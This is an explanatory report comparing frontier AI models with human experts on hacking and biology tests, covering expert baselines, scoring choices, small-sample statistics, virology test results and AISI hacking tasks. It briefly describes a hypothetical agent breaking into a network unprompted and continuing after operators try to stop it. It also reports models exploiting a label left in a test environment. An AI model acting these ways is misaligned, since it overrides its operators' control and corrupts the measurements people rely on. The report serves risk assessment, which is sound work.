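# How far AI models exceed human experts in hacking and biology, and what that means for risk

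## What it means for an AI model to outperform experts

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They now score above human specialists on many tests of computer hacking and biology. Nearly all of them are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and respond in writing. A model given tools such as a command line or a web browser can also work as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal with little human direction.

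The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has been testing AI models since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, a model first outscored biologists with doctorates on AISI's open-ended biology questions at the beginning of 2024. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could finish any of its expert-level hacking tasks. The two results measure expertise differently. For biology, AISI compared the model's scores with those of people with doctorates who answered questions. For hacking, AISI grades tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them, and the top grade requires ten years or more. These grades are fairly loose. An apprentice has under one year of experience in the report's summary, but one to three years in its glossary.

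### What hackers and laboratory biologists do

Hacking means making a computer system do something its owner never meant to allow. A hacker looks for a flaw in a program or network, writes code that takes advantage of it (an exploit), and often uses the access gained on one machine to reach others. Security testers do much the same with the owner's permission, then report what needs fixing. The work involves reading a lot of other people's code, network settings, and the raw instructions of programs whose source code is secret. A zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, is especially valuable because no fix exists when the first attack comes.

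Testers of AI models have borrowed the artificial problems that hackers train on. A capture-the-flag task is a puzzle that the player solves by finding a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is larger. It is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks, and the player has to chain many steps together.

Laboratory biologists grow cells and microbes, copy and assemble DNA, and run experiments with them. They do part of the job at a desk, where they design the experiment, analyse data and write the protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a procedure. The rest is wet lab work, which is hands-on work with biological material. Experiments often fail for reasons that aren't in any protocol, and finding the reason takes tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. An experienced researcher may see that something is wrong with a dish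 a day before any measurement confirms it. A written test can include questions about such things, but it doesn't measure how well someone does the hands-on work.

Both skills are dual-use, meaning they can be used for harm as well as good. Finding a software flaw takes the same ability whether the finder reports it or exploits it. Methods for studying how a virus infects cells help vaccine researchers, and some would also help a person who wanted to start an outbreak. A model that scores high in either field could therefore do more good and more harm, but the score alone doesn't show how much of each.

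### Four meanings of "superhuman"

Suppose a group of experts takes a difficult test. Their average score is 40%, the best expert scores 70%, and they reach 85% when they pool their answers. A model scores 65% on the same test. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common.

This model is well above the average expert, so a headline saying that AI had beaten the experts would be accurate. But the best expert would still give better answers than the model, and the team would do better again, since its members know different things and can catch each other's mistakes. Teams usually do the serious work in both fields, so the comparison with a team is often the one that matters in practice, but evaluators make it least often.

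"Superhuman" can also mean beyond anything humans have done. Even a score of 100% on the invented test could not show this, because somebody had to know the answers to mark it. The evidence has to come from outside such tests, for instance from a flaw that no one had found or a scientific result that no one had reached. Such a discovery still wouldn't show that no human could have made it, because people may not have looked.

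Writers on AI mix these meanings up. Researchers studying forecasts of world events often ask whether a model has reached the level of "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of prediction. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this can mean either the top individual forecasters or the combined predictions of several. In one study it describes, each participant answered 20 of 200 questions, and the researchers compared the models with the combined answers. Combining predictions tends to cancel individual errors, so a group's combined predictions can be much harder to beat than those of a typical member.

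The same confusion arose earlier over tests of language understanding, where models passed the human scores years ago. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) concluded that claims at the time of superhuman performance in natural language understanding (NLU) were not adequately grounded. One of its recommendations is to publish each person's answers so that readers can work out the best and worst human scores. In the invented example, an average alone would not show that one expert scored 70%.

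*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever claims a model is superhuman usually chose the tasks. A model can outscore every expert it is compared with on virology questions without being a better virologist than any of them, if the questions leave out most of what virologists do.

### The same gap in accuracy, rank, time, cost and reliability

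Even when everyone agrees on who the experts are, the gap can look larger or smaller depending on how the evaluator states it. In the invented result above, the model scored 65% and the average expert scored 40%.

| Way of stating the gap | Average expert | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 65% | 25 percentage points |
| Correct answers, relative to the expert | 40% | 65% | 62.5% higher |
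| Wrong answers | 60% | 35% | 42% fewer |
| Odds of a correct answer | 0.67 | 1.86 | 2.8 times |

All four lines are correct, and a press release could use any of them. AISI describes the best models as almost 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The experts scored 44%, so the models scored a little over 80%, a large lead of just under 40 percentage points. A reader who took "90% better" to mean percentage points would calculate a score above 100%, which is impossible.

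A percentile shows where the model would rank among the experts, which depends on how the human scores are spread. Suppose ten experts score 70, 68, 66, 40, 36, 30, 28, 24, 20 and 18. Their average is 40 and their best score is 70, as before, and the model's 65 beats seven of the ten. If the scores were instead 70, 45, 42, 40, 38, 36, 35, 33, 31 and 30, the average and the best score would be the same, but the model would beat nine of the ten, all except the outlier who scored 70.

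A model can be much faster than an expert without being more accurate. AISI reports that models write detailed laboratory protocols within seconds, while a human expert needs several hours. If the two protocols were equally good, the model would be no more accurate but at least a thousand times faster. Cost is only loosely related to time. If a run costs $20 and succeeds 65% of the time, each success costs about $31 on average, plus the cost of checking which runs succeeded. Checking is almost free when a computer can do it automatically, but it may cost more than everything else when it requires an experiment.

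Reliability is the easiest measure to overlook. A score of 65% may mean that the model always solves the same 65 questions in a hundred, or that it solves any given question about two times in three. In the second case, if each try is independent, the model has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 12% chance of succeeding all five times. It would therefore almost always be enough for someone who needs a single success and can recognise it, but would usually fail someone who needs five steps in a row to go right.

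One measure joins time and reliability. A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, developed it at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. They timed skilled people on a range of software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted this curve for each model:

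p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures human working time, not how long the model can or does run.

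Kwa and colleagues also calculated the horizon at 80% success, which was four to six times shorter than at 50%. Under the formula with natural logarithms, the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), so a fivefold difference corresponds to a β of about 0.86. On such a curve, a model with a ten-hour horizon at 50% success has a two-hour horizon at 80%. Anyone who reports only the larger number is choosing a level of reliability for the reader.

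### How evaluators make an expert baseline

An expert baseline is the measured performance of human specialists on the same test that the model takes. It depends on a series of decisions by the evaluators, each of which can change the human score by as much as the gap they want to measure between the experts and the model.

The first is whom to recruit. AISI's biology and chemistry baselines come from people with doctorates or "equivalent professionals", which the institute says can include people with four or more years in biosecurity policy. A biosecurity policy specialist may know very little about cell culture. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that the word "expert" is open to wide interpretation and can cover expertise with little bearing on the threat in question. Recruiting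 everyone from one research group is also risky, since colleagues tend to share the same gaps in knowledge.

Matching questions to each expert's specialty matters just as much. McCaslin and colleagues include a made-up example of good reporting, in which microbiologists average 71% on questions in their own specialty and 58% on questions outside it. A model that scored 65% would beat the microbiologists on questions outside their specialty but not on questions within it. Broad tests favour models because their training data includes something about every subfield, and no human specialist has read that widely.

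Kwa and colleagues measured a similar effect in software. They gave the same real problems from one of METR's code repositories to the people who maintained the code and to outside contractors with relevant skills. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers' times. So a model that matches "a professional" on such work may only match one who is new to the code.

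How people are paid affects how much effort they put into a task. METR paid its contractors bonuses for finishing a task and for being faster than others, which rewarded them for making a quick guess or giving up on a hard task and moving to the next. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for these contractors in the same way as for the models and got about an hour and a half, although the contractors could spend up to eight hours on a task. The researchers consider that figure artificially low. If a model had a two-hour horizon, its lead over the contractors would mostly reflect the bonus scheme and wouldn't show that it had overtaken professional engineers.

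Tight time limits and a lack of resources also put human experts at a disadvantage. No biologist works with ten minutes, no reference books and no search engine, while the model can still draw on the reference material it learned in training. Open internet access makes the comparison fairer, but it also lets participants use AI models. METR recorded its contractors' screens and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. It allowed such tools on one part of its task set, and Kwa and colleagues note that the human scores there may be too high as a result.

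The format of a test can also make people do worse than they are able to. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) uses a distinction from cognitive science between performance, what someone scores, and competence, what someone is able to do. On METR's 5-to-15-minute tasks, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so their times only partly reflected how long the work itself took.

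Most of these faults favor the model. Some choices favor people instead, such as letting them use AI tools, comparing the model only with the best person, or giving people a week and the model one attempt. Weak elicitation also favors people. Elicitation is the effort (tools, prompts, computing budget, repeated attempts) that testers put into bringing out a model's full ability. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model, and its score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points with no change to the model itself. The institute says its results may generally understate what models can do. Academic papers can understate it further. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published evaluations, attributes the shortfall to testing outdated models, testing weaker models from the same family, and setting models up badly.

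### Measured times and estimated times

Statements such as "a task that takes an expert ten hours" are based either on timing experts as they do the task or on an estimate by someone who knows the field. Kwa and colleagues had timings for 148 of their 169 tasks and relied on researchers' estimates for the other 21. AISI's task lengths, in both hacking and software, are all expert estimates.

Timing people is better, though it has its own bias. Kwa and colleagues averaged only the successful attempts. On the longest tasks, more than half of the attempts often failed, so the recorded time came from a quicker and luckier minority. This makes long tasks look shorter than they are and understates the ability of the models that complete them.

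Estimates can be too high or too low, and there is no recording to check them against. If the experts at AISI consistently guessed ten hours for work that takes five, every time horizon based on those guesses would be twice as long as it should be. The growth rate would not change, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the ratio between old and new horizons the same. Claims about how fast the horizons grow are therefore more reliable than claims about how long they are, and Kwa and colleagues say that they trust their trend more than the figure for any single model.

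### What the published guidance asks for

Guidance on human baselines is new and mostly voluntary. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how many people took the test, their qualifications, and how the evaluators recruited them. They also ask for the time allowed, the resources available, the incentives, any differences between the human and AI versions of the test, and a measure of uncertainty for the human score. They want these details because a poorly motivated group gives an artificially low baseline, which leads people to overstate the risk from a model. They ask developers without a human baseline to explain why and offer another point of comparison.

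*BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading AI tests, awards a test the full 15 points for reporting human performance only if it also explains how its designers obtained the human score. A score without that explanation earns 10. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and models the same instructions, answer format and tools. It also recommends recruiting the people from the general adult population with at least a secondary education. That sample suits a study of general intelligence, but it would set far too low a bar for a claim about experts.

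Practice has lagged behind. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria and found noticeable differences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on automated tests, which was open for public comment until the end of March 2026. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST concedes that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

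### How much a small sample can show

Human experts are expensive and long tests of agents are slow, so many comparisons use about ten attempts. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals for some results from samples of this size and, for contrast, from two larger samples.

| Successes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55–99.7% |
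| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74–100% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21–40% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50–70% |

The lower end of each interval is the true success rate at which a result at least this good would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which a result at least this bad would be equally rare. For 12 successes in 12 attempts, the lower end solves p¹² = 0.025, which gives p = 0.735. A model that succeeded in all 12 attempts could therefore still fail about a quarter of the time over many more attempts.

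In a small test, a model can score twice as high as experts by chance. If experts succeed in 3 attempts out of 10 and a model in 6 out of 10, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives about a 37% chance that two equally able groups would differ by at least this much. With 30 and 60 successes out of 100 attempts each, the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The reliability of a comparison also depends on how many different tasks and people it covers. AISI runs each model ten times on each task. Ten runs give a decent idea of how the model does on that task but almost no idea of how it would do on another, so the institute calculates its margins of error from the variation between tasks. The same applies to people. If three experts answer a hundred questions each, they produce 300 answers, but a fourth expert might still be much better than any of them.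 Statisticians have methods for separating these sources of variation, and NIST has tried one family of them on the results of 22 frontier models. None of these methods can correct a biased baseline. If the experts were working outside their specialty, adding more of them would only give a more precise estimate of how well experts do outside their specialty.

### The model alone, the person it helps and the product on sale

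Most of the scores reported in the news measure what a model can produce on its own after skilled testers set it up.

Outperforming experts is different from making people more capable. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. Researchers measure it by giving one group the model and another group only the internet. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government institutes that test AI, lists uplift studies separately from assessments of expert capability. A model that outperforms experts may still give a beginner little uplift, because the beginner may not know what to ask or may follow the one wrong sentence in an otherwise excellent answer. An expert may gain nothing from a model that scores below her, or she may gain a lot because it covers parts of the problem she never studied.

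The product that customers use also has safeguards: refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on who gets access. A model that refuses half the questions on a test of dangerous biology will score badly even if it is capable of answering them. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards approximate what someone could get by defeating them, while tests with safeguards show what most users get. However, an earlier OpenAI model scored higher with safeguards on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the training used to remove refusals from the other version had slightly damaged it.

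For an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, the distinction between the versions with and without safeguards largely disappears. The developer no longer hosts the model, so it cannot monitor use or withdraw a faulty release, and AISI notes that users can disable the safeguards cheaply. The score without safeguards is therefore the relevant one.

Discussions of these abilities usually raise two kinds of harm, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people cause by deliberately using a model for it, as when a criminal directs an agent to break into a company's network. Loss of control is an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct. An example would be an agent with a harmless assignment that broke into the same network on its own and carried on after its operators tried to halt it. Both break-ins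 might involve the same hacking skill, but a person chose the target in the first. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an extreme version of loss of control, in which humanity loses control of very powerful systems that pursue unintended goals. AISI calls this possibility uncertain but says many experts take it seriously.

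## Biology questions answered by both experts and models

*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) introduced the VCT, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as why an experiment failed and what to change before the next attempt. The virologists who took it averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%. Several developers now run the test on their new models, so later results show how the comparison has changed.

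### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

Virologists with doctorates, or working towards them, wrote the questions, and other virologists reviewed them. According to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*, the designers wanted questions about things a competent laboratory researcher should know, but hard enough to need expertise. Each question describes a situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's public report on tests of its September model, explains that an answer counts as correct only if the test-taker selects every true statement and no false ones.

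The questions cover isolating viruses, altering their genes, growing tissue and troubleshooting. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, helped create the test. It chose methods with dual-use potential and left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

Thirty-six virologists provided the expert baseline. Each answered only questions in their own specialty and could use the internet. o3's 43.8% is its score on the full test, so its average and the experts' average come from different sets of questions. Götting and colleagues therefore compared o3 with each virologist on only the questions that person had answered. o3 did better than 94% of them, or about 34 of the 36.

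Other models also scored well above the virologists' average. eWeek lists scores from 33.6% to 38.6% for models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### Why the virologists scored so low

Virologists' 22.1% average is low in large part because the marking gives credit for a question only if every statement in it is judged correctly, so it doesn't mean they give bad advice four times out of five. If someone judges each of a question's n statements correctly with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole question right is qⁿ. The table uses this formula to show the accuracy on each statement that some VCT scores would imply if every question had six statements.

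| Score on whole questions | Implied accuracy on each statement |
|---|---|
| 22.1% (average virologist) | 78% |
| 43.8% (o3) | 87% |
| 55.8% (GPT-6 Astra) | 91% |
| 67.4% (Grok 4.6) | 94% |

These figures are approximate, since statements about the same experiment are related and some are harder than others. But they show how all-or-nothing marking widens the gap. The model scored twice as high as the virologists, while its implied accuracy on each statement was only nine percentage points higher.

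This way of marking makes guessing less effective. Random guessing gets a quarter of the answers right on an ordinary test with four options, but on the VCT it gets only one in 16 right when a question has four statements and one in 1,024 when it has ten. The marking also suits some laboratory problems, where the experiment still fails if only two of three mistakes are corrected.

The choice of questions also lowers the experts' scores. A difficult test leaves out what everyone in the field knows, so virologists got no credit for the routine problems they solve every week. Many questions also depend on tacit knowledge. Someone who has spent years with one cell type may have met a problem that an equally good colleague has never seen. The test didn't let that colleague ask around or run another experiment, as they would in a real laboratory.

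Mistakes in the answer key could also explain some of the low score. Reviewers can miss an error, and experts who answer that question correctly are then marked wrong. Later models have scored well above 50%, which makes it unlikely that most of the key is wrong, unless those models had learned its answers.

### Scores since 2025

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every virologist who had taken the test. Only one other model SecureBio had tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done that before. Models had outscored the average virologist a year or more earlier.

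Comparing a model with the best individual expert favors people slightly more than it seems to, because the model has to beat lucky scores too. An expert who would get 22% right in the long run has a standard error of about nine percentage points on 20 questions, so some of the 36 will have scored above their long-run average by chance. On another SecureBio test, the only expert to outscore GPT-5.5 had answered two questions.

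SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next flagship, which was released to a limited group in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra followed in September and scored 55.8% in OpenAI's own test and 57.8% in SecureBio's. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) from xAI, Elon Musk's company, reports higher scores of 67.4% for Grok 4.6 and 65.5% for its predecessor, Grok 4.5, both without the safeguards that ordinary users encounter.

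| Model | Date of test or report | Tester | VCT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Götting and colleagues | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | SecureBio | about 54% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | xAI | 67.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | September 2026 | SecureBio, reported by OpenAI | 57.8% |

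xAI's number needs some caution. Astra's 57.8% was the highest VCT score SecureBio had recorded, although xAI had already published a figure almost ten points higher. Either SecureBio hadn't tested Grok 4.6 or it got a lower result. xAI gives no margin of error and no human score beside its own, so the figure is best read as the developer's claim until someone else repeats the test. Even if it is ten points too high, Grok 4.6 would still be far above the average virologist.

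SecureBio's margin of error of ±0.3 percentage points for GPT-5.5 covers only variation between repeated runs on the same questions. The 95% margin is about ±5 points when the choice of questions is also taken into account. The rise from o3 to the models of 2026 is clearly larger than that, but the differences between GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are not. Because these models all answered the same questions, small differences between them are somewhat more meaningful than the margin suggests.

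New models do not always score higher. thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra's successor scored slightly lower on the group of biology tests that OpenAI uses for its "High" risk level. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls the same model the best in the world for scientists, based on different tests, including one on interpreting biological data.

Teams of experts are harder to beat than individuals. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that recent models working alone score 55% to 61% on the VCT, level with teams of the top virologists. If that is right, these models match expert teams on this test but don't clearly outperform them.

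### Questions that models refuse to answer

Newer models decline some of the questions, and testers count those refusals differently. OpenAI counts a refusal as a wrong answer in its main score. It also calculates an upper bound that counts refusals as correct, which raises Astra's score from 55.8% to 63.1%. SecureBio excludes refused questions, a method that would give Astra about 60% on OpenAI's figures.

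Leaving out refused questions can inflate a model's score, because the remaining questions aren't a random sample. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions in SecureBio's test on dangerous human pathogens. It scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered, but those may have been the easier ones.

On one of OpenAI's tests, whether the model beats the experts depends on how refusals are counted. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The experts' most common answers were right 80% of the time, so the model is being compared with something closer to a panel than an individual. Astra got 38 questions right (63%) and refused 16. Its score is 86% if refusals are left out and 90% if they are counted as correct. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its reported biology scores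 to changes in refusal training, so a rise or fall in scores may be weak evidence of a change in what the model knows.

### Other question sets

In *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight sets of biology questions, including genetics, molecular biology, DNA cloning, biosecurity and virology. Each model took each test ten times. On the VCT questions without images, the top score rose more than fourfold over the period, and o3 scored about twice as high as the virologists. Several models also matched or beat experts on other difficult sets, including cloning problems from LAB-Bench, a collection of research tasks made by the non-profit FutureHouse.

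Justen also found that scores on some older question sets had levelled off well below 100%, probably because some of the official answers were wrong. Scores still seem to be flat on one of these sets, the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of potentially dangerous knowledge. Grok 4.5 scored 90.9% on it and the newer Grok 4.6 scored 90.0%. Once models reach such a ceiling, researchers can no longer use the test to tell which model is better.

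SecureBio has also written several tests similar to the VCT. One covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on it, higher than every expert who took part. This is evidence that models do well on more than obscure virology.

World Class Biology requires the model to write its own answer instead of giving it a list of statements. SecureBio wrote the 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world have. A rubric lists points each answer must include and errors it must avoid. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, again above every human expert, so the models' lead doesn't depend on being shown the right answer. Astra, though newer, scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol in the results OpenAI published, 61.6% against 67.6%.

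### The UK institute's questions, images and protocols

AISI has two private sets of questions that require written answers, one for chemistry and one for biology. Each has more than 280 questions on designing experiments, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models passed the chemists in the third quarter of 2024, about half a year after they passed the biologists. By late 2025 the best model scored about 61% in biology, which was 60% higher than the experts' score in relative terms.

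On the troubleshooting questions in these sets, experts scored 38% in chemistry and 44% in biology. A model first outscored them in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 every frontier model AISI tested could.

A group of language models marks these answers, because people would take far too long to read them all. These automatic markers may be biased, for example towards long and fluent answers, which models write more readily than a busy chemist does. AISI says that checking the quality of its automatic markers remains a priority.

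Models lagged experts for longer on questions with images. AISI wrote questions that imitate a beginner's requests for help in the laboratory, each with a photograph of a dish of bacteria or an instrument reading. The experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three groups of these questions. Until 2025, models gave much worse advice than a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory would. In the second quarter of 2025, a model outscored the experts on two of the three groups.

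AISI has also asked models to write complete laboratory protocols. Two models score each protocol on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that at least one essential part is missing and the procedure can't work. Models first wrote protocols that passed this threshold in late 2024. AISI then tested selected protocols in a wet lab to check the scores, and found the protocols feasible. This is better evidence than a written score alone, although a protocol that can work in one laboratory may still fail often when someone else follows it.

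The same research found that the best models struggled to design a whole plasmid, a small circle of DNA. When AISI gave them the reference numbers of DNA sequences in an online database, they fetched the right sequences every time, but they made other mistakes, such as joining the pieces in the wrong order.

### ProtocolQA, where experts stayed ahead

ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench, uses common published protocols altered to contain a serious error. Each question describes the bad result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI converted 108 of the original multiple-choice questions to short-answer format and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of wet lab experience. It uses the 80th percentile of their scores, 54%, as its expert baseline.

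OpenAI's models have scored below the expert baseline. GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, reportedly scored 43.8%. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% if its refusals are counted as correct, so refusals can't explain the shortfall. The same model scored well above a similar expert baseline on OpenAI's other troubleshooting tests.

| Question set | Expert line | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
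|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% (80th percentile) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 54% (80th percentile) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% (most common expert answer) | 63.3% | 90.0% |

TroubleshootingBench, the second test in the table, is the best one to contrast with ProtocolQA because both require short answers about mistakes in protocols. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used and wrote three questions about each. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several of its steps. Twelve other experts then took the test.

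The experts did much better on ProtocolQA than on TroubleshootingBench, while Astra did somewhat worse. One likely reason the experts did better is that many biologists have carried out the common procedures in ProtocolQA and know how they go wrong, whereas few have used another laboratory's private version of a method. Unfamiliarity would also explain part of the large gap on the VCT, where the questions are much further from everyday work. A model's lead over experts may therefore be smallest on the procedures that experts use most.

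The expert lines are also imprecise, because an 80th percentile calculated from 19 people depends mostly on the three or four best scorers, and one calculated from 12 people on the best two or three. A model that scores below the 80th percentile may still do better than most of the group, so Astra's 41% doesn't show that it is worse than a typical scientist.

xAI reports very different results on a test with the same name. Grok 4.5 scored 87.0% and Grok 4.6 scored 79.6%, about twice as high as Astra. Both figures correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 108, so xAI may well have used the same protocols. But it describes the task as finding the single most important mistake, while OpenAI asks how to fix the procedure, and the two companies may also differ in how strictly they mark. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that developers' reports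 were weak on exactly the details that would settle this, namely examples of test material and a full account of elicitation.

xAI's 79.6% doesn't show that a model has passed the experts, because their 54% came from OpenAI's version of the test, under OpenAI's marking. They might have scored much higher on xAI's version. On OpenAI's version, the experts were still ahead of OpenAI's most capable model in September 2026.

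### Whether models have seen the answers

If a model's training data included the test questions, the model could score well through memorization. There is some risk of this with the VCT, because several companies hold copies to run it. The risk is greater with ProtocolQA, because FutureHouse published its questions in 2024.

The results don't fit the idea that models simply memorised the answers. Astra scored higher on TroubleshootingBench, which uses procedures that aren't available online, than on ProtocolQA, which uses published ones. If it were relying on memorisation, it should have done better on ProtocolQA, assuming the two sets were otherwise equally hard. Models also do well on the Gryphon Scientific questions, which OpenAI says are unpublished, and on AISI's private question sets.

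SecureBio has responded by continuing to write new tests. Astra scored 57.8% on the original VCT and 57.7% on a second version, VCT-v2. If VCT-v2 contains mostly new questions, memory of the old ones can't have added much to the score.

Models can also pick up clues from the way testers set up a test. In an OpenAI test on protein binding, a model had to identify which of five designed proteins bound to a target. It wasn't supposed to know that exactly one protein in each group did, but some early versions of the model worked this out from the label "single_true", which the testers had left in the computer environment. Keeping the questions secret would not have prevented this. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly for this reason. The clue didn't help Astra, which scored zero.

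### From answering to doing

The most serious objection is that someone who can answer questions about experiments may be unable to run one. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, one of the groups behind the VCT, told *TIME* that earlier models had theoretical but not practical knowledge. He thinks models are now gaining "a concerning amount of practical knowledge", according to eWeek. The VCT's questions cover practical matters, but they describe the problem clearly and include all the relevant facts, which take skill to notice in a laboratory.

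SecureBio accepts much of the objection. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe the organisation's shift from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it expands what people could do with biology. Some of its newer tests give models software and a task to finish. In one, the model must write code for a laboratory robot that moves small amounts of liquid. GPT-5.5 beat the median human expert, though not necessarily every expert, on this and two related computer-based tasks. It sometimes failed for trivial reasons, such as badly indented code.

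Long conversations with a model can reveal strengths and weaknesses that test scores don't show. Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours questioning two early versions of GPT-5.5. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished study. It also misread a scientific paper and defended the mistake under further questioning until a scientist pointed it out. SecureBio's reviewers found GPT-5.6 Sol useful even to experts, but people still had to make up for its limits in judgement and perspective.

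Models do less well when the answer has to come from an experiment rather than from a virologist. OpenAI gave Astra measurements for about half of 411 small changes to a human protein and asked it to predict the results for the rest, none of which had been published. On the usual measure, R², perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than guessing the average result score 0. Astra scored 0.40, below the 0.60 that OpenAI had set as the level of concern after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI doesn't report any predictions by those experts, so it is unclear whether a human specialist would have done better than Astra.

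People who use a model also don't get the full benefit of its ability. Biology novices who took the VCT with a model's help scored 28%, about half of what recent models score alone, and the first randomised trial in a wet lab found no significant benefit for beginners, as Hindustan Times reports. Tacit knowledge may be only part of the reason. A later analysis of the trial's transcripts by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found that the models often gave participants incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

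## Hacking tasks and contests attempted by both experts and models

On most of the biology tests, experts and models answered the same questions, so their scores are easy to compare. Hacking tests seldom come with a human score. Evaluators usually describe the human comparison in years of experience or hours of work, such as a task that takes an expert twelve hours. People and AI agents have also competed directly a few times, mostly in 2025.

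### The UK institute's expert-level tasks

AISI has a suite of 95 capture-the-flag tasks in four tiers, from novice to expert. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, every current frontier model has solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026, so those tasks no longer show which model is better. AISI now relies on advanced tasks it developed with the security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. These tasks include reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), exploiting memory errors, attacking encryption and unpacking disguised malware.

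| Model | Developer | Pass rate on the expert tier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% |

The difference between the top two is within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 passed 99% of the time on the practitioner tier, one level down, so that tier too has little room left to show improvement. The Decoder reports that AISI attributes these abilities to general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding. AISI ran the tests in spring 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, so 71.4% may no longer be the best a model can do.

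These pass rates are hard to compare with those of human experts because there is no pass rate for people. AISI's ten-year grade for the top tier doesn't mean that everyone with ten years of experience could solve these tasks. Someone excellent at attacking encryption might fail most of the reverse-engineering ones. So the 71.4% pass rate doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 is ahead of the experts, or by how much.

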